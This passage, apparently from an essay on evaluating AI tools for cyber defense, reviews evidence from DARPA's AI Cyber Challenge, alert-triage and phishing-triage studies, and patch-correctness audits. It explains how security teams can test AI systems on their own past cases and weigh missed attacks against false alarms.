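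The first published rates came from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, which stated that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities (77%) and patched 43 (61%). The organisers later established that only 63 had been planted. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the corrected final rates as 86% found and 68% patched, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. In one place it describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities that the systems had identified, but 43 of 54 would be 80%. The 54 includes every vulnerability that at least one of the seven systems found, so a company running one system should expect a lower rate. An audit that recounts the results and states the denominator would correct errors like these.

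Planted flaws may also differ from those in a defender's own software. Between the final and March 2026, the teams found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 real projects, so their systems were useful outside the competition. But according to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams first had to modify the systems to find real flaws instead of synthetic ones and to write reports that people could read. One team, Trail of Bits, built an entirely new system to analyse the software inside medical devices.

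A model that triages alerts may lack facts that only the defender's staff know. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant built for a university's security team. Analysts closed 26 alerts as benign after the assistant had called them uncertain. Fifteen came from one rule, which triggers when a computer opens a certain kind of tunnel to the internet. The analysts knew these alerts were probably harmless because students at the university often set up such tunnels, but none of the assistant's tools contained that information. A team can prevent some of these errors by giving the model written notes on what is normal locally, and can find others by testing the model on the team's past cases.

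A deployed system may also perform worse than its parts did in testing. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, ran two simple patching agents in the laboratory. One of them could patch a flaw in the network tool Wireshark. The winning team's system included the same agent but failed to patch the flaw, because it allowed 30 minutes per vulnerability and spent most of that time compiling Wireshark. In the laboratory, the two agents together patched nine vulnerabilities that no competing system solved. A defender should therefore test the complete system with its real time limits and workload.

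Human review doesn't always catch the remaining errors. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested the company's phishing triage agent by having 167 security analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts saw the agent's verdicts, a few of which Bono had deliberately made wrong. Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without AI. Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect.

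Bono concludes that analysts needn't review the emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it. That is reasonable if the agent misses very few attacks. If it misses 20%, as Bono assumes in the less favourable scenario, a team that reviews only the flagged emails would catch about 70% of attacks. Reviewing every email would raise that to about 81%, as calculated from the trial's results. The analysts might do better still if they recorded their own judgment before seeing the agent's.

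### Confidence in a system and in one output

Confidence in a system is a belief about how often its outputs will be right. Confidence in a single output also depends on the type of output and the evidence that comes with it, so it can be much higher or lower than confidence in the system.

In the university study, analysts processed 108 tickets with the assistant and kept its verdict on 72 of them (67%). Judging by the counts in Banstola and colleagues' paper, they kept all 38 benign verdicts, 22 of the 30 malicious ones and 12 of the 40 uncertain ones. An analyst who knew only the average would trust the uncertain verdicts too much. The analysts had read the assistant's report before they decided, so their agreement does not show that its verdicts were accurate. The 38 benign verdicts are the kind that misled analysts in Bono's trial.

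A reader can more easily trust a single output when it comes with evidence the model could not have invented. In work by Banstola and colleagues, an assistant at first described in words what it had found in other security tools, and analysts were unwilling to accept these descriptions even when they were correct. Banstola and colleagues then had the software attach a screenshot of each tool's page, which the model could not produce because it wrote only the text. Analysts used the assistant on three tickets in the four weeks before this change and on 105 in the following two months.

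Many models leave out the evidence a reader would need. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on investigations of long, stealthy intrusions. The models gathered enough evidence to establish 44% of the attacker's actions that could be found in the logs, but the records they cited in their reports supported only 25%.

### Checking by execution

The easiest model output for a defender to check is a vulnerability with a test case that reproduces it. A patch that has passed tests and review is harder to check, and an alert judged benign is harder still. The attribution of an attack and a verdict that software contains no problems are the hardest.

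A person or program can check a reported vulnerability by running the test case and seeing whether the software fails. A failure is strong evidence that a flaw exists, though somebody still has to judge how serious it is. If the software doesn't fail, that is weaker evidence that the report is wrong. One flaw in the AI Cyber Challenge caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once threw away valid proofs.

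The competition also tested whether the systems could judge other tools' reports. The organisers sent out 13 reports of possible vulnerabilities, eight valid and five invalid. Three teams relied mainly on proofs and confirmed a report only when it matched a proof they had. One of them confirmed seven reports and another confirmed one, all correctly. The third confirmed eight, but two were invalid reports that it had wrongly matched to its proofs. None of the three could identify a report as invalid, since failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. Two other teams had a model judge all 13 reports, and got 10 and 9 right.

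### Patches that pass their tests

A patch can stop a crash by breaking the feature that caused it. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from OpenSC, a set of smart card tools. The vulnerable code took a number from a file's name and used it as a position in a list without checking that the list was long enough. The developers' fix rejected numbers that were too large. An incorrect patch rejected every valid name, so the program stopped crashing but could no longer create the files. The patch still passed the project's tests, because none of them tried to create such a file.

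Wrong patches of this kind are common. Zhang and colleagues had two reviewers check patches that had passed the automatic tests in their laboratory runs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 patches for general software. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) describes a manual check of patches for the Linux kernel.

| Source | Patches that passed the first checks | Further check | Result |
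|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code | 53 | Two reviewers | 20 wrong (38%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, second agent | 57 | Two reviewers | 26 wrong (46%) |
| *Patch correctness in automated program repair* | 877 | All the developers' tests | 68 wrong (8%) |
| *Patch correctness in automated program repair* | The same 877 | Comparison with the developers' fix | 260 suspicious (30%) |
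| *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* | 31 | Comparison with the developers' fix | 14 wrong (45%) |

The wider set of developers' tests had missed 215 of the 260 suspicious patches. But a suspicious difference isn't always an error. Reviewers examined 77 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51.

Several of these results come from old models. Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and GPT-4o wrote the kernel patches. Current models probably write fewer wrong patches, but a weak set of tests is no better at catching the ones that remain.

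Patches also fail because they block only one route to a flaw. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) explains that a patch can pass every check based on the original crash while the underlying defect can still be reached another way. *P2Patch* (2026) reports that further testing defeated accepted patches in 41% of runs across 101 known vulnerabilities. This problem predates AI. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists incomplete fixes in the widely used Python packages PyYAML, Pillow and Django that led to later vulnerabilities.

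Better checks can catch many of these errors. Sarker and Lahiri compared how the original and patched programs behaved on harmless inputs. A correct patch should usually change only how the program handles the dangerous input. Existing checks detected 6% of the patches that had changed the program's behaviour in other ways, and this comparison raised the figure to 64%. It also flagged some patches by the program's own developers, who had changed other behaviour on purpose. A person therefore has to decide whether each difference is acceptable, but the comparison gives them a specific input to examine.

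In the competition, the share of submitted patches that were correct ranged from 23% to 100% across teams. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several proofs, search for new crashes after patching, or have a model review the patch. The team whose patches were all correct used strict filters, but Zhang and colleagues think it may also have faced easier flaws.

### Benign alerts

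An analyst soon discovers that a model has wrongly escalated an alert, but a wrongly closed one may go unnoticed until the attacker has done damage.

The best of the five standard methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed 40% of attack alerts. The calculated share of harmless alerts among those it closed was still about 92%, because most alerts are harmless. Closing every alert in the same set without reading it would have been right 82% of the time.

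The evidence behind a closed alert matters more than the model's average performance. Across the five methods, the model closed 1,148 alerts after its searches returned no records. Of these, 211 (18%) came from attacks. With four of the five methods, the model also retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though closing an alert ends the investigation. A team could require the model to find evidence of a harmless cause, such as a scheduled software update, before it closes an alert.

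Tests that give the model the relevant evidence avoid this difficulty. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 judged 98% of 100 alerts correctly when it received the relevant network traffic with each one. Tsegai and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an older model, so the search for evidence isn't the only reason for the gap between the two results. On a second set of 35 alerts, GPT-5's accuracy was 97%, but only five of the alerts were attacks and it caught four of them, so its true detection rate on such attacks could be anywhere from 38% to 96%.

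When a model runs a longer investigation, the analyst has more output to check. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent designs on simulated attacks hidden among hundreds of thousands of ordinary events. The agents had to list the addresses, domains and web links that the attacker had used. They found 82% to 88% of them, but only 61% to 72% of the items they listed were correct. An analyst can check each listed item before blocking it, but the list doesn't show the 12% to 18% that the agents missed. The researchers work for Legion Security, which sells products for such investigations.

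### Attribution and "no problem found"

Nobody can run a test to check a model's attribution of an attack. Different groups use the same tools, and some imitate others to mislead investigators. Confirmation may come years later or never, so a team can't collect enough settled cases to measure how often the model is right. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) reports that language models still have significant difficulty with the earlier step of identifying the attacker's methods. A team can use a model's attribution as a lead, but should not base a public accusation on it.

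A verdict of "no problem found" is a claim about every part of the software and every possible input, so a single overlooked flaw makes it false. Its value depends on the model's recall. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a program contains one serious vulnerability, and ignore false alarms. If the model has a recall of *r* and finds nothing, the chance that the vulnerability is there becomes

(1 − *r*) / (2 − *r*)

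If a system with 86% recall reports no vulnerability, the chance that one is present falls from 50% to 12%. All seven competition systems together achieved that recall. With the 13% recall of Claude Opus 4.8 in Semgrep's 2026 test, the chance falls only to 47%.

A team can make a model's verdict on its code more useful by recording which files and types of flaw the model examined. It can also add known flaws to a private copy of the software and count how many the model finds. This measures recall on the team's own code, although real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

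### An acceptance test on past cases

A defender can test most of the four premises at once by running the model on the defender's own past cases. These need to be cases the model can't have seen, such as closed tickets that never left the organisation. The defender should remove the final report and any later notes that contain the answer. Amouyal and colleagues change the victim, the attacker's addresses and the timing in each simulated attack, so a memorised answer would be wrong. A defender can do the same with old tickets if it changes the details consistently in every log.

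The test also has to include clean cases, or it can't measure false alarms. Bono drew 93 reported emails at random, and experts found that 11 were malicious and 82 were not. The mix was realistic, but 11 attacks are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. The agent caught all of them, and the 95% interval still runs from 74% to 100%. A team would do better to test every confirmed attack in its records and a random sample of the clean cases, then calculate the rates of missed attacks and false alarms separately. Its records contain only the attacks that somebody noticed, so the team should add others from exercises in which colleagues or contractors simulate an intrusion.

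Next, the team settles on the configuration it intends to use, including the model's access to logs. It runs each case several times to see whether the verdict changes, but uses most of a limited budget to test more cases rather than repeat the same ones.

The people who score the results should write down the right answer for each case before they see the model's. Old tickets may contain mistakes, so the scorers should re-examine the evidence instead of copying the recorded verdict. If the team also wants to compare the model with its analysts, the scorers shouldn't know whether the model or an analyst produced each answer.

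Finally, the team weighs missed attacks against false alarms. Bono's trial gave analysts four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a clean one. The table uses the nine-to-one weighting from *SIR-Bench* and counts each missed attack as nine false alarms. It compares the two models in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, first on the 100 balanced alerts and then on 1,000 alerts of which 10 are attacks.

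| Alerts | Model | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 attacks, 50 harmless | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 50 attacks, 50 harmless | GPT-5 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| 10 attacks, 990 harmless | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 79 | 79 |
| 10 attacks, 990 harmless | GPT-5 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the better choice on the balanced set, but GPT-5 is far better when attacks are rare. This changes again if a missed attack costs more than about 200 false alarms, which is plausible for a company that could lose its customer records. (The measured differences are only two and four alerts in 50, so a real decision would need more data.)

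The team should set the pass mark before it sees any results. Even if the model catches all 20 past attacks in a small test, the team can be 95% confident only that the model would catch at least 86% of similar attacks.

### Updates and live checks

The team has to repeat the test when the configuration or the defender's own systems change. In the university study, the researchers revised the assistant's instructions and changed its model during the four months analysts used it, so the results mix several configurations. An agent that succeeds with one set of logs may fail when a company keeps logs for less time or records fewer events, so Wang and colleagues built 370 cases under seven different logging conditions.

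After an update, the team can run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the results case by case. Both versions may get 90 of 100 cases right but fail on different ones, and the new version may have started to miss a serious type of attack. If the new version gets eight cases wrong that the old one got right, and only one right that the old one got wrong, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The team should then keep using the old version, if the supplier still offers it, until the team understands the failures. It should also replace some of the cases regularly so that nobody tunes the prompt to a fixed set.

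Between updates, analysts can re-investigate a random sample of live outputs without seeing the model's verdict. This is slow for closed alerts, because if one in 100 is really an attack, the team needs a sample of about 300 to have a 95% chance of including one. Testing with simulated attacks is quicker, because the team knows how many it added and can count how many the model closes. The team can also insert a few deliberately wrong verdicts, as in Bono's trial, to see whether analysts are still checking the model's work. It must track these verdicts and correct them before anyone acts on them.

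### Whether small teams can afford this

Someone who handles security alone at a small company might reasonably object that this testing would take longer than the work it is meant to save. The cost is mostly labour. In the laboratory runs by Zhang and colleagues, the two agents used about $341 worth of model output, but checking the 110 patches that passed the automatic tests took two person-weeks, or roughly 45 minutes per patch.

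The prices that suppliers and organisers quote can also mislead a small buyer. DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task, but according to its presentation, this is the cost of one success of any kind, such as a proof or a judgment on a report. The seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing and models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted vulnerabilities they patched, although that money also paid for duplicated work and for finding real flaws. Zhang and colleagues point out that small teams need versions that run cheaply on a single machine.

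Sharing test sets would spread the work of building them. A group of hospitals, for example, could pool old cases, pay experts once to label them and keep the set private. In the United States, the councils through which critical industries coordinate their security could organise this, and DARPA has already briefed several of them on the competition's tools. But a shared set may leak, members have to remove confidential details, and the set can't include the local facts that determined how the university's tunnel alerts were judged.

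Small teams could do less testing of their own if suppliers were audited. One audit can show hundreds of customers that a supplier's reported success rate is correct and applies to the product on sale, and the supplier can repeat the test after each update. But the auditor can't know whether the test cases resemble a particular customer's alerts, or whether that customer has anyone to check the results. Each customer still needs to run a short test on its own data, perhaps with 20 old attacks and 50 clean cases, which would reveal a serious mismatch but not a small one.

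A team that can't do even that can limit what it relies on the model for. It can accept only vulnerability reports that include a working test case, which it can check as they arrive, and use the model to prioritize alerts but not to close them.
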